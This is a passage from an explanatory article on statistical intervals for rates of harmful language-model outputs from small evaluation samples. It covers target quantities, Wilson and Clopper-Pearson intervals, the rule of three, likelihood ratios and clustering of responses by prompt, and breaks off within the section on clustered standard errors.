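# Reliability of model-based intervals for rates of harmful outputs from small samples

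## What does an interval around a harmful-output rate claim?

Developers and outside testers use sampling to estimate how often a language model produces harmful output. They send the model a set of prompts, collect one or more responses to each, and have a judge (a person or program) label each response harmful or not. The harmful-output rate is the probability that a response drawn under stated conditions is labeled harmful. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this rate depends on the model, the way of eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (who is assumed to attack, and how) and the sampling protocol, so changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Because a second round of sampling would give a somewhat different share of harmful responses, testers report an interval, a range of values around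 the observed share.

Small rates of harmful output matter because deployed models answer many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each, produces about one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. At a billion queries a day, the same rate means about a thousand harmful outputs. Yet an evaluation of 1,000 independent responses would find no harmful outputs 99.9% of the time at that rate.

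### One dataset, several rates

Suppose an evaluator writes 40 prompts of one kind and samples 25 responses to each. Of the 1,000 responses, 6 are harmful, 5 to one prompt and 1 to another. The observed share is 0.6%, but "the rate" could mean several different things. The exact rate that an interval has to cover is called its target quantity.

| Target quantity | Estimate from the example | What would vary if someone repeated the evaluation |
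|---|---|---|
| Rate per response on these 40 prompts | 0.6% | The responses |
| Rate per response on new prompts of the same kind | 0.6% | The prompts and the responses |
| Share of these prompts that can ever yield harm | At least 5% (2 of 40) | The responses |
| Rate per response in deployment | None without a further assumption | Users, their prompts and the settings of the system |

The top two rows have the same estimate but need different intervals. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes them for tests of correctness as benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends the fixed set for comparing two models on the same problems,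 and the wider population when the problems stand in for a range of tasks. Ye also gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Every repeat on those problems gives the same score, so the fixed set has no sampling error, but the score on a fresh draw of problems could still be well away from one half.

In the 40-by-25 example, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error in an estimate) is about 0.23 percentage points for these 40 prompts and about 0.51 for new ones, though the second figure is unreliable because it rests on two prompts that happened to yield harm. An analyst who pools all 1,000 responses and treats them as independent yes-or-no trials gets 0.24, which is nearly right for the fixed set but less than half of what new prompts require. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the same mistake on coding problems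 in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, with 16 models and five runs on each of 99 problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. In the harm example, the pooled interval is only slightly too wide for the fixed set because no prompt comes close to yielding harm every time.

The share of prompts that can ever yield harm is much harder to estimate. A prompt with a true rate of one in a thousand gives 25 harmless responses 97.5% of the time, so the 38 clean prompts may all be capable of harm. Ye shows that counts like these support an informative lower bound but no useful upper one. Data from Angell and colleagues suggest how far the lower bound can be from the true share. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. When they took one greedy response per request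 (the model picks its most probable token at each step), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful output on 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The change from greedy to random decoding may account for some of the increase, but the share kept rising for all five models as the samples accumulated. An evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing a target defined over a fixed number of responses, such as the share of prompts that yield harm at least once in 25 responses.

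For deployment, the example gives no bound at all unless someone supplies an assumption that links the test prompts to what users will send.

The same table of counts can be used to estimate other targets. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the probability of a harmful output on a single fixed prompt, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. That probability still depends on conditions such as temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is. For one prompt and one model, they saw no harmful samples at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, compute the average rate over a fixed set of prompts, the rate for the worst prompt in the set, and the number of prompts whose rate passes a threshold.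 In the example, the average is 0.6% and the worst prompt's observed rate is 20%.

Besides the target, a reader needs to know the trial unit, which is what counts as one observation. The example has 6 harmful responses in 1,000 if the unit is a response, and 2 harmful prompts in 40 if the unit is a prompt. Kaur found the two mixed in Anthropic's published model card for Claude 2. Among 328 test prompts, the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases. With prompts as the unit, the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had drawn five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, that number could be from 4 to 20, and the share per response from 0.24% to 1.22%. Kaur argues that when a human attacker adapts each attempt to the last, the unit is the whole campaign,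 so a campaign of a hundred probes counts as one trial.

### From counts to an interval

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data at each possible value of the rate. If one of the 38 clean prompts had a true rate of 4%, 25 independent responses would all be harmless with probability $0.96^{25} = 0.36$. At a true rate of 20%, the probability would be $0.8^{25} = 0.004$, so the clean result is about 95 times as probable under the lower rate.

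A likelihood does not yet give any probability to the rate itself. For that an analyst needs a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate before the data come in. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, the distribution after the data. Kher and colleagues use the common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, a Beta distribution, which has two shape numbers, α and β, and lives on the range from 0 to 1. It makes the arithmetic easy:

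$$\text{Beta}(\alpha,\ \beta)\ \longrightarrow\ \text{Beta}(\alpha + r,\ \beta + n - r)$$

after $r$ harmful responses in $n$. The flat prior Beta(1, 1) gives equal weight to every rate between 0 and 100%. For the clean prompt it turns into Beta(1, 26), whose mean is 1/27, or 3.7%.

A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. In the example, a flat prior gives a Beta(7, 995) posterior, and the central 95% of it runs from 0.28% to 1.30%. This calculation treats all 1,000 responses as independent draws at one common rate, which is a bad simplification here.

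A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, and it needs no prior. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval because it guarantees this coverage when trials are independent and share a common rate. For 6 harmful responses in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.22% to 1.30%. The observed count would be surprising if the true rate were outside that range. At 0.22%, the chance of six or more harmful responses is 2.5%, and at 1.30%, the chance of six or fewer is 2.5%.

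Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval procedure produces an interval containing the true value, and it can differ from the advertised 95%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena platform for testing models in mathematics, simulated 1,000 fresh evaluations on a fixed benchmark, with four answers per question, and counted how often each of five kinds of 95% interval contained the true score. Coverage ranged from 87.75%, for intervals too narrow for their label, to 98.83%, for intervals wider than necessary.

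The two intervals for the example are nearly the same, but they mean different things, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The 95% in the confidence interval describes how the procedure performs over many repeats. Once the data are in, the range from 0.22% to 1.30% either contains the true rate or doesn't, and the method gives no probability that it does. For anyone who accepts the prior and the likelihood, the credible interval means that the true rate lies between 0.28% and 1.30% with 95% probability. This prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, and a reader who finds that unreasonable need not accept the conclusion.

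A confidence interval depends on the rule for when to stop sampling, even when the data are the same. Suppose the evaluator had instead decided to sample until the sixth harmful response, and it came on the thousandth draw. The data are still 6 in 1,000 and the likelihood has the same shape, so the credible interval does not change. The upper end of the confidence interval falls from 1.30% to 1.16%, because this plan could have produced a different set of samples. Kher and colleagues choose each prompt based on the results so far, which leaves their posteriors valid but breaks confidence intervals that assume a sample size set in advance.

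### What makes an interval model-based

The sampling design is how the evaluator chose the prompts, at random or otherwise, and how many responses they sampled from the model for each. Some intervals depend on little beyond this design. For the prompt with 5 harmful responses in 25, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 6.8% to 40.7%. It assumes that the 25 responses are independent draws under the same settings, which the evaluator can arrange. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) extends the idea to whole test sets. It treats the full set as a finite population, draws a random sample with known probabilities, and requires intervals to cover the true average over repeated draws, with no assumption about where the set came from.

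A model-based interval is one whose position or width depends on assumptions beyond the sampling design, such as a prior, a pooling structure or a fitted curve. For example, an analyst might assume that the 40 prompts resemble one another and use the other 39 to pull the worst prompt's estimate below 20%. The new interval would probably be narrower, and the extra precision would come from the assumed resemblance. Kawano and colleagues explain that model-based estimates often reduce variance by introducing some bias, so a fair test has to measure their total error. In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from mixed models, regressions that estimate a difficulty for each question. NIST acknowledges that these models require more assumptions, though they also provide some ways to check those assumptions.

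An interval can be model-based even without an explicit prior or regression. The pooled interval of 0.22% to 1.30% is model-based when read as a statement about new prompts, because that reading assumes every prompt has the same rate. The example is strong evidence against this assumption. If all 40 prompts shared one rate, the chance that at least five of the six harmful responses came from a single prompt would be about 1.5 in a million.

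### Why harmful outputs are a hard case

The most familiar interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for rare events such as harmful outputs. Bowyer and colleagues point out that it shrinks to zero width when the sample contains no events. With a true rate of 0.1% and 1,000 independent responses, 37% of samples would contain no harmful outputs, giving an interval from 0 to 0 that excludes the true rate.

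The samples are also small, partly because good test material is expensive. Bowyer and colleagues note that specialized benchmarks often have tens to hundreds of examples per task, and cite a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated US$2 million. Formulas that become accurate as the sample grows can be inaccurate at that size.

The observations also come in clusters whose members tend to agree, such as several responses to one prompt or several prompts made from one template. In the example, a single prompt produced five of the six harmful responses. If the evaluator had happened to leave that prompt out, the observed rate would have been 1 in 975, about 0.1% instead of 0.6%.

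## What can a small independent sample show?

Suppose for now that every response is an independent draw at one common rate, as if the evaluator wrote a new, unrelated prompt for each. The 40-by-25 example breaks this assumption. But for a claim about new prompts, clustering adds uncertainty, so if 1,000 independent responses cannot support a conclusion, 1,000 clustered ones cannot support it either.

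Two results are enough to compare the methods. One is the example's 6 harmful responses in 1,000, treated as independent. The other is 0 in 520, which a model would score if it gave one harmless response to each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public dataset.

### Three intervals for the same count

Score each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. At a true rate $p$ this score has variance $p(1-p)$, and the share of harmful responses among $n$ independent ones has variance $p(1-p)/n$. By the central limit theorem the distribution of that share approaches a normal curve as $n$ grows, and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Nobody knows $p$, so the textbook interval puts the observed share $\hat p = x/n$ in its place, where $x$ is the number of harmful responses:

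$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 6 in 1,000 this gives 0.6% plus or minus 0.48 points, or 0.12% to 1.08%.

The formula fails at low counts because it uses $\hat p$ in place of $p$. With no harmful responses, everything under the square root is 0, which is why the interval for 0 in 520 has zero width. With one, two or three harmful responses in 1,000, the lower end of the interval is negative. When Bowyer and colleagues applied the formula to real results from a set of 20 tool-use questions and from the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, some intervals had zero width or extended outside the range from 0 to 100%.

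Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids the substitution. It keeps every rate $p$ for which the observed share lies within $z = 1.96$ of that rate's own standard deviations:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $p$, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

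The interval's center is the share of harmful responses an evaluator would get after adding about two harmful and two harmless responses to the data. For 6 harmful responses in 1,000, the center is 0.79% and the interval runs from 0.28% to 1.30%. With no harmful responses, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 0.73% for 520 responses.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the normal curve and works from exact binomial probabilities. Its ends, $p_L$ and $p_U$, solve

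$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. These are the 2.5% chances at either end of the 6-in-1,000 interval, written for any count.

| 95% interval | 6 in 1,000 | 0 in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.12% to 1.08% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.28% to 1.30% | 0% to 0.73% |
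| Clopper-Pearson | 0.22% to 1.30% | 0% to 0.71% |

The upper end of the interval matters most for a safety claim. At 6 in 1,000, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson upper ends agree to two decimals, but the normal interval's is too low, at 1.08%, and so understates how high the rate could be.

### When no harm appears

A clean result has a simple upper bound. The probability that $n$ independent responses are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. Find the rate at which this probability has fallen to $\alpha$:

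$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 520 responses, the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. At any higher rate, 520 responses would contain no harmful outputs less than 5% of the time.

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is close to $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or $2.996/n$. Statisticians round this to $3/n$ and call it the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever the literature reports a complication rate of zero, and gave it for samples above 30. For a sample of 30, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. The rule is always slightly too cautious, but the difference shrinks as the sample grows.

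Eypasch and colleagues call $3/n$ the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, but it is a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side, so with no events its upper end is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, the formula that Nazeri and colleagues use. This is about $3.7/n$, which is why the table gives 0.71% for Clopper-Pearson rather than 0.57%. An evaluator who cares only about the upper end can reasonably use the one-sided bound if they choose it in advance. If they instead plan a two-sided interval and switch to the one-sided bound after seeing no harmful outputs, their intervals will exclude a true rate just above 0.57% in about 6% of samples, rather than the nominal 5%.

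In the 40-by-25 example, each of the 38 clean prompts produced 25 harmless responses, which gives a one-sided bound of 11.3% on that prompt's rate of harmful outputs. If all 1,000 responses had been harmless, the bound on their common rate would have been 0.30%. Halving a bound requires twice as many clean responses, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million. The bound doesn't depend on the true rate, so 520 harmless responses give a bound of one in 174 whether the model fails once in 500 queries or once in a billion.

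The lower end of the interval stays at zero until a harmful output is observed. Nazeri and colleagues, who study a single prompt with a very small chance of harm, object that such an interval gives no evidence that the chance is above zero. They also note that both ends jump when a harmful output is observed. If response 521 were harmful after 520 harmless ones, the upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would rise from 0.71% to 1.06% and the lower end from 0 to 0.005%.

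### Why coverage jumps about near zero

The formulas differ in coverage, which can drop abruptly for rare events when the sample grows slightly. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates exact coverage for the normal interval and its alternatives. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage of the 95% normal interval rises slowly with sample size to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592.

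Adding one trial can sharply reduce coverage because counts are whole numbers. A sample of 592 can produce only 593 different intervals, one for each possible count, and coverage is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain the true rate, here 0.5%. With one event, the upper end of the normal interval is just above 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592. About 15% of samples at this rate have exactly one event, and at 592 trials all of their intervals miss the true rate. Coverage then recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and falls to 85.2% at 954, when the interval for two events also falls below the true rate. Coverage oscillates somewhat for any interval computed from the count alone, though Brown and colleagues found less oscillation in the better methods.

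Brown and colleagues collected the advice in 11 popular textbooks on when the normal interval is safe to use. A common rule is that the expected numbers of events and non-events must both be at least 5, or 10 in some books. They showed that coverage in large samples can still be as low as 87.5% under the rule of 5 and 92.6% under the rule of 10. The 6 harmful responses in 1,000 would meet the rule of 5 if the observed count is taken as the expected one.

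Wilson's interval is also unreliable at some rates very close to zero. When the true rate is about $0.18/n$, or roughly one in 5,700 for a sample of 1,000 responses, its coverage drops to 83.8%. About 84% of samples would contain no harmful responses, and the interval would start at 0 and include the true rate. The other 16% would contain at least one, and even one puts the interval's lower end just above the true rate, so these misses overstate the harm. The normal interval's misses at low rates mostly understate it, because the interval shrinks to the single point 0 when a sample contains no harmful responses.

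Clopper-Pearson intervals guarantee coverage, but they are wider as a result. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only where the guarantee is essential. For samples of 40 or fewer, they prefer Wilson's interval or one built from a Beta prior. For larger samples, they suggest a variant of Wilson's interval that is easier to compute.

If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 independent responses will contain one harmful output on average. In this case, the normal interval covers the true rate 63% of the time, Wilson's interval 92% and the Clopper-Pearson interval 98%. A tester who has to defend an upper limit on harm has good reason to accept the Clopper-Pearson interval's extra width, which is small in absolute terms at such low counts. When the sample contains no harmful outputs, the table shows that the Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly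 shorter than Wilson's.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to compare interval methods for language-model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the simulation five times with different random seeds. For each of the 80,000 datasets in a round, they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. At 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data to see how much the average moves, also fell short of their stated coverage, and both methods produced wider intervals than necessary for the coverage they achieved. Wilson intervals and credible intervals from a flat Beta prior came close to their stated levels even in the small samples, while Clopper-Pearson intervals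 were too wide.

This is good evidence against the normal interval but weaker evidence about rare harm. With true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, only about one in a hundred lies below 1%, so the 92.5% average barely reflects the rates where coverage is worst. At a true rate of 1% and 100 responses, the normal interval's coverage is about 63%. The design also favors the credible interval, because the analysis used the same flat prior that generated the true rates, which guarantees correct average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions but kept the flat prior, the credible intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones, and often better.

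### How much a clean result should change a belief

After a clean result, rates above the upper bound are implausible. A regulator may have a narrower question, such as whether a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. Kaur addresses this case in a single-author preprint of July 2026 from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the published sample sizes follow from the formulas.

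Call the worse rate $p_u$ and the acceptable one $r p_u$. Kaur mostly takes $r$ as one half, on the ground that a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio for a clean result compares its probability at the two rates:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^n$$

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. With 520 responses, the ratio is 0.77 for a choice between 0.1% and 0.05%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. For a choice between 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result gives a ratio of 0.073, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

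Turning the formula around gives the number of clean responses needed to push the ratio down to a chosen threshold $\tau$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln[(1-p_u)/(1-rp_u)]} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}$$

| Aim of the evaluation | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of a clean result at the worse rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
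| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The columns are values of the worse rate. The row for a 5% chance is the rule of three used for planning, about $3/p$ responses. Kaur calls a clean result from a model at the worse rate "false certification". At a rate of 1 in 1,000, its probability is 59.4% with 520 prompts and 73.1% with the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another public test set. These figures are the chance that a model with that rate passes. Calculating the chance that a model which has passed has that rate would also require knowing how common such models were to begin with.

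A regulator can set the threshold by weighing how bad each kind of mistake would be. If it considers the two rates equally likely at the start, and thinks deploying an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, a result with no harmful outputs has to cut the odds of the worse rate a hundredfold. That takes 915 responses if the worse rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

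These numbers depend on which two rates the analyst compares. If the worse rate is 1 in 1,000, halving its odds relative to the acceptable rate takes 1,386 clean responses when the acceptable rate is half the worse one, but only 770 when it is a tenth. The number required grows without limit as the two rates get closer. The strength of the evidence from a clean result is therefore undefined until the analyst specifies both rates, whereas the bound of 1 in 174 doesn't require that choice.

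Showing that one model is safer than another is harder still, because both rates are unknown. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. In Kaur's simulations, the test detected that fall 22.6% of the time with 520 prompts per model. For a single model, 520 prompts with no harmful outputs would be more than enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

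### One harmful response against none

With one harmful response in $n$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-rp_u}\right)^{n-1}$$

Kaur reports both ratios in bits. As plain ratios, for 520 responses and an acceptable rate of half the worse one, they are:

| Worse rate | Ratio after no harm | Ratio after one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
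| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.974 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

When the rates being compared are very low, a sample with no harmful responses barely changes the odds of the worse rate, while a sample with exactly one almost doubles them. One harmful response cannot do more than double the odds, because the worse rate is only twice the acceptable one. The two results shift the odds equally, in opposite directions, when the worse rate is about $0.69/n$. Below that, one harmful response shifts them more than none does. For 520 responses, this rate is 0.133%, or 1 in 750, and there no harmful responses multiplies the odds by 0.71 and one multiplies them by 1.41.

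Kaur concludes that above the crossing rate of about 0.13%, a sample with no harmful responses is stronger evidence than a sample with one, by a factor of 1.4 (in bits) at a rate of 1%. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misread because both results can favor the same rate. At 1%, one harmful response in 520 favors the acceptable rate, since about five would be expected at the worse rate. A clean sample favors the acceptable rate more strongly. Kaur notes that one harmful response favors the worse rate only below twice the crossing rate, or about 0.27%. A clean sample therefore outweighs a harmful response that is evidence of danger only between 0.13% and 0.27%.

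A single reproduced example is close to decisive evidence that a model *can* produce some harmful output, which is a separate question from how often it does. If the procedure for finding and confirming an example gives a false positive 1% of the time, and would always find one in a capable model, then an example is 100 times as probable from a capable model as from an incapable one. Finding no example is only weak evidence when the output is rare, because that result is probable for both kinds of model.

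### Where more responses stop being practical

Kaur also claims that some harms are too rare for any feasible benchmark to certify as absent. If budgets allow at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of the worse rate once that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Angell and colleagues collected over three million responses per model, so this ceiling is too low for the rate on a fixed set of requests. But those responses came from only 313 requests, so the ceiling may still be generous for claims about new prompts. Fewer trials are needed if the judge also flags borderline responses, because it then counts a more common event.

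A better method of eliciting harm can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 without a harmful output, if unsafe models produce harmful outputs 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, even five failed campaigns would cut the odds less than ninefold. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore little help in interpreting a failure unless the rate against safe models is known too. Kaur made these campaign success rates up for illustration. To measure real ones, a team would have to run its campaign against models known to be unsafe and models known to be acceptable, and the second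 is harder to arrange.

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that it is often impossible to demonstrate the reliability required of the most critical programs, even where the programs may achieve it. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that the paper was prompted by requirements that some systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, a 95% bound at that level needs three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. An evaluator of language models can run many copies at once and collect a million responses far faster than an engineer can log a million hours on one machine, but would still need three billion independent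 responses, all harmless, to establish a bound of one in a billion.

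## How much do repeated responses and related prompts count?

The 40-by-25 example has 1,000 responses but only 40 prompts, and responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. How well repeated responses can substitute for new prompts depends on how much of the variation is between prompts and how much is within them.

### Variation between prompts and within them

Let $\theta_i$ be the true harmful-output rate of prompt $i$. Suppose the evaluator draws $k$ prompts at random from a wider population and samples $m$ responses to each. The observed share for prompt $i$ varies around $\theta_i$ with the binomial variance $\theta_i(1-\theta_i)/m$. The rates $\theta_i$ also differ from prompt to prompt. By the law of total variance these two sources add, and the overall observed share has variance

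$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $\theta_i$ between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $\theta_i(1-\theta_i)$ within them. Sampling more responses per prompt raises $m$, which shrinks only the within-prompt term. Writing more prompts raises $k$, which shrinks both.

In the example, one prompt has an observed rate of 20%, another has 4%, and the other 38 have zero. The variation among responses to the same prompt gives an estimate of 0.00517 for $\sigma_w^2$. The 40 observed rates have a variance of 0.00103. Subtracting the part due to within-prompt noise, 0.00517/25 or 0.00021, leaves 0.00082 as the estimate of $\sigma_b^2$. Dividing each of these two parts by 40 and taking the square root shows that variation between prompts contributes 0.45 percentage points to the standard error and variation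 within them contributes 0.23. The total standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.51 percentage points. For a claim about these 40 prompts only, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points, because variation between prompts no longer contributes.

If those two variances were right, other designs would have these standard errors for new prompts:

| Design | Responses | Standard error |
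|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts, 25 responses each | 1,000 | 0.51 points |
| 40 prompts, 100 responses each | 4,000 | 0.47 points |
| 40 prompts, unlimited responses | No limit | 0.45 points |
| 200 prompts, 5 responses each | 1,000 | 0.30 points |
| 160 prompts, 25 responses each | 4,000 | 0.25 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 response each | 1,000 | 0.24 points |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made the same split for language-model benchmarks and worked through a case where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case $\sigma_w^2$ is twice $\sigma_b^2$, so a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats reduce the variance more in the harm example, where $\sigma_w^2$ is about six times $\sigma_b^2$. Going from one response per prompt to 25 removes 83% of the variance, and no number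 of repeats can remove more than 86%.

Setting the temperature to zero makes every repeat the same and removes the within-prompt variance, but Miller advises against it. In the evenly spread case, if the model at temperature zero always gives whichever answer was more probable before, each question's score becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The average score can also change. Under the same assumption, prompts that yield harm 20% and 4% of the time would never yield it at temperature zero, so the results in the example would show no harm.

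New prompts usually cost more than extra responses. If writing a prompt costs as much as sampling $c$ responses, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest with $m = \sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$ responses per prompt. With the estimates above, the best $m$ is 25 if a prompt costs as much as 100 responses, and 8 if it costs as much as 10.

### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, written $\rho$, puts the same split into one number. It is the correlation between two observations in the same cluster, such as two responses to one prompt. Given the prompt's rate, two responses to it are independent, so they covary only because that rate differs from prompt to prompt, and their covariance is $\sigma_b^2$. Each response has total variance $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average rate. So

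$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Replacing $\sigma_b^2$ with $\rho\,p(1-p)$ and $\sigma_w^2$ with $(1-\rho)\,p(1-p)$ in the variance formula gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{km}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction is what the variance would be if all $km$ responses were independent. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. It is 1 when $\rho$ is 0, and $m$ when $\rho$ is 1 and every response to a prompt is the same.

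In the example, squaring the ratio of the clustered standard error (0.51 points) to the independent one (0.24) gives a design effect of about 4.3. With $m = 25$, this makes $\rho$ about 0.14. Dividing 1,000 by 4.3 gives an effective sample of about 230, the number of independent responses that would give the same standard error. As $m$ grows, the effective sample approaches $k/\rho$, so with 40 prompts and this $\rho$ it cannot exceed about 290.

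Miller recommended clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that computes the standard error from the data without assuming one $\rho$ for all clusters. Apart from a negligible correction, the formula is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is the score of observation $i$ in cluster $c$, $\bar s$ is the overall mean and $n$ is the total number of observations. Each clean prompt falls 0.15 short of the 0.15 harmful responses expected at the average rate. The worst prompt exceeds it by 4.85 and the other affected prompt by 0.85. The squares add up to 25.1, and the standard error is 0.50 points, or 0.51 after the usual correction for having only 40 clusters. The worst prompt alone supplies 94% of that sum.

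Miller computed clustered and plain standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, and the adjustment ranged from slight to large. The clustered error was 1.10 times the plain one on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, where each cluster is a set of reading-comprehension questions about one passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages. With ten versions of each question, that ratio implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library that implements these formulas, cites the threefold figure as the effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. But that figure came from different questions about a shared passage, so it is not evidence about repeated responses to one harmful prompt.

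### Two affected prompts are too few for the usual intervals

The normal interval with the clustered standard error is 0.6% plus or minus 0.99 points, or −0.39% to 1.59%, although a rate can't be negative. If all the harmful responses had come from one prompt, the clustered standard error, with its correction for the number of clusters, would have equaled the estimated rate, whether that prompt yielded one harmful response or 25. The interval would then always run from −0.96 to 2.96 times the estimate. With no harmful responses, both the clustered and plain standard errors are zero.

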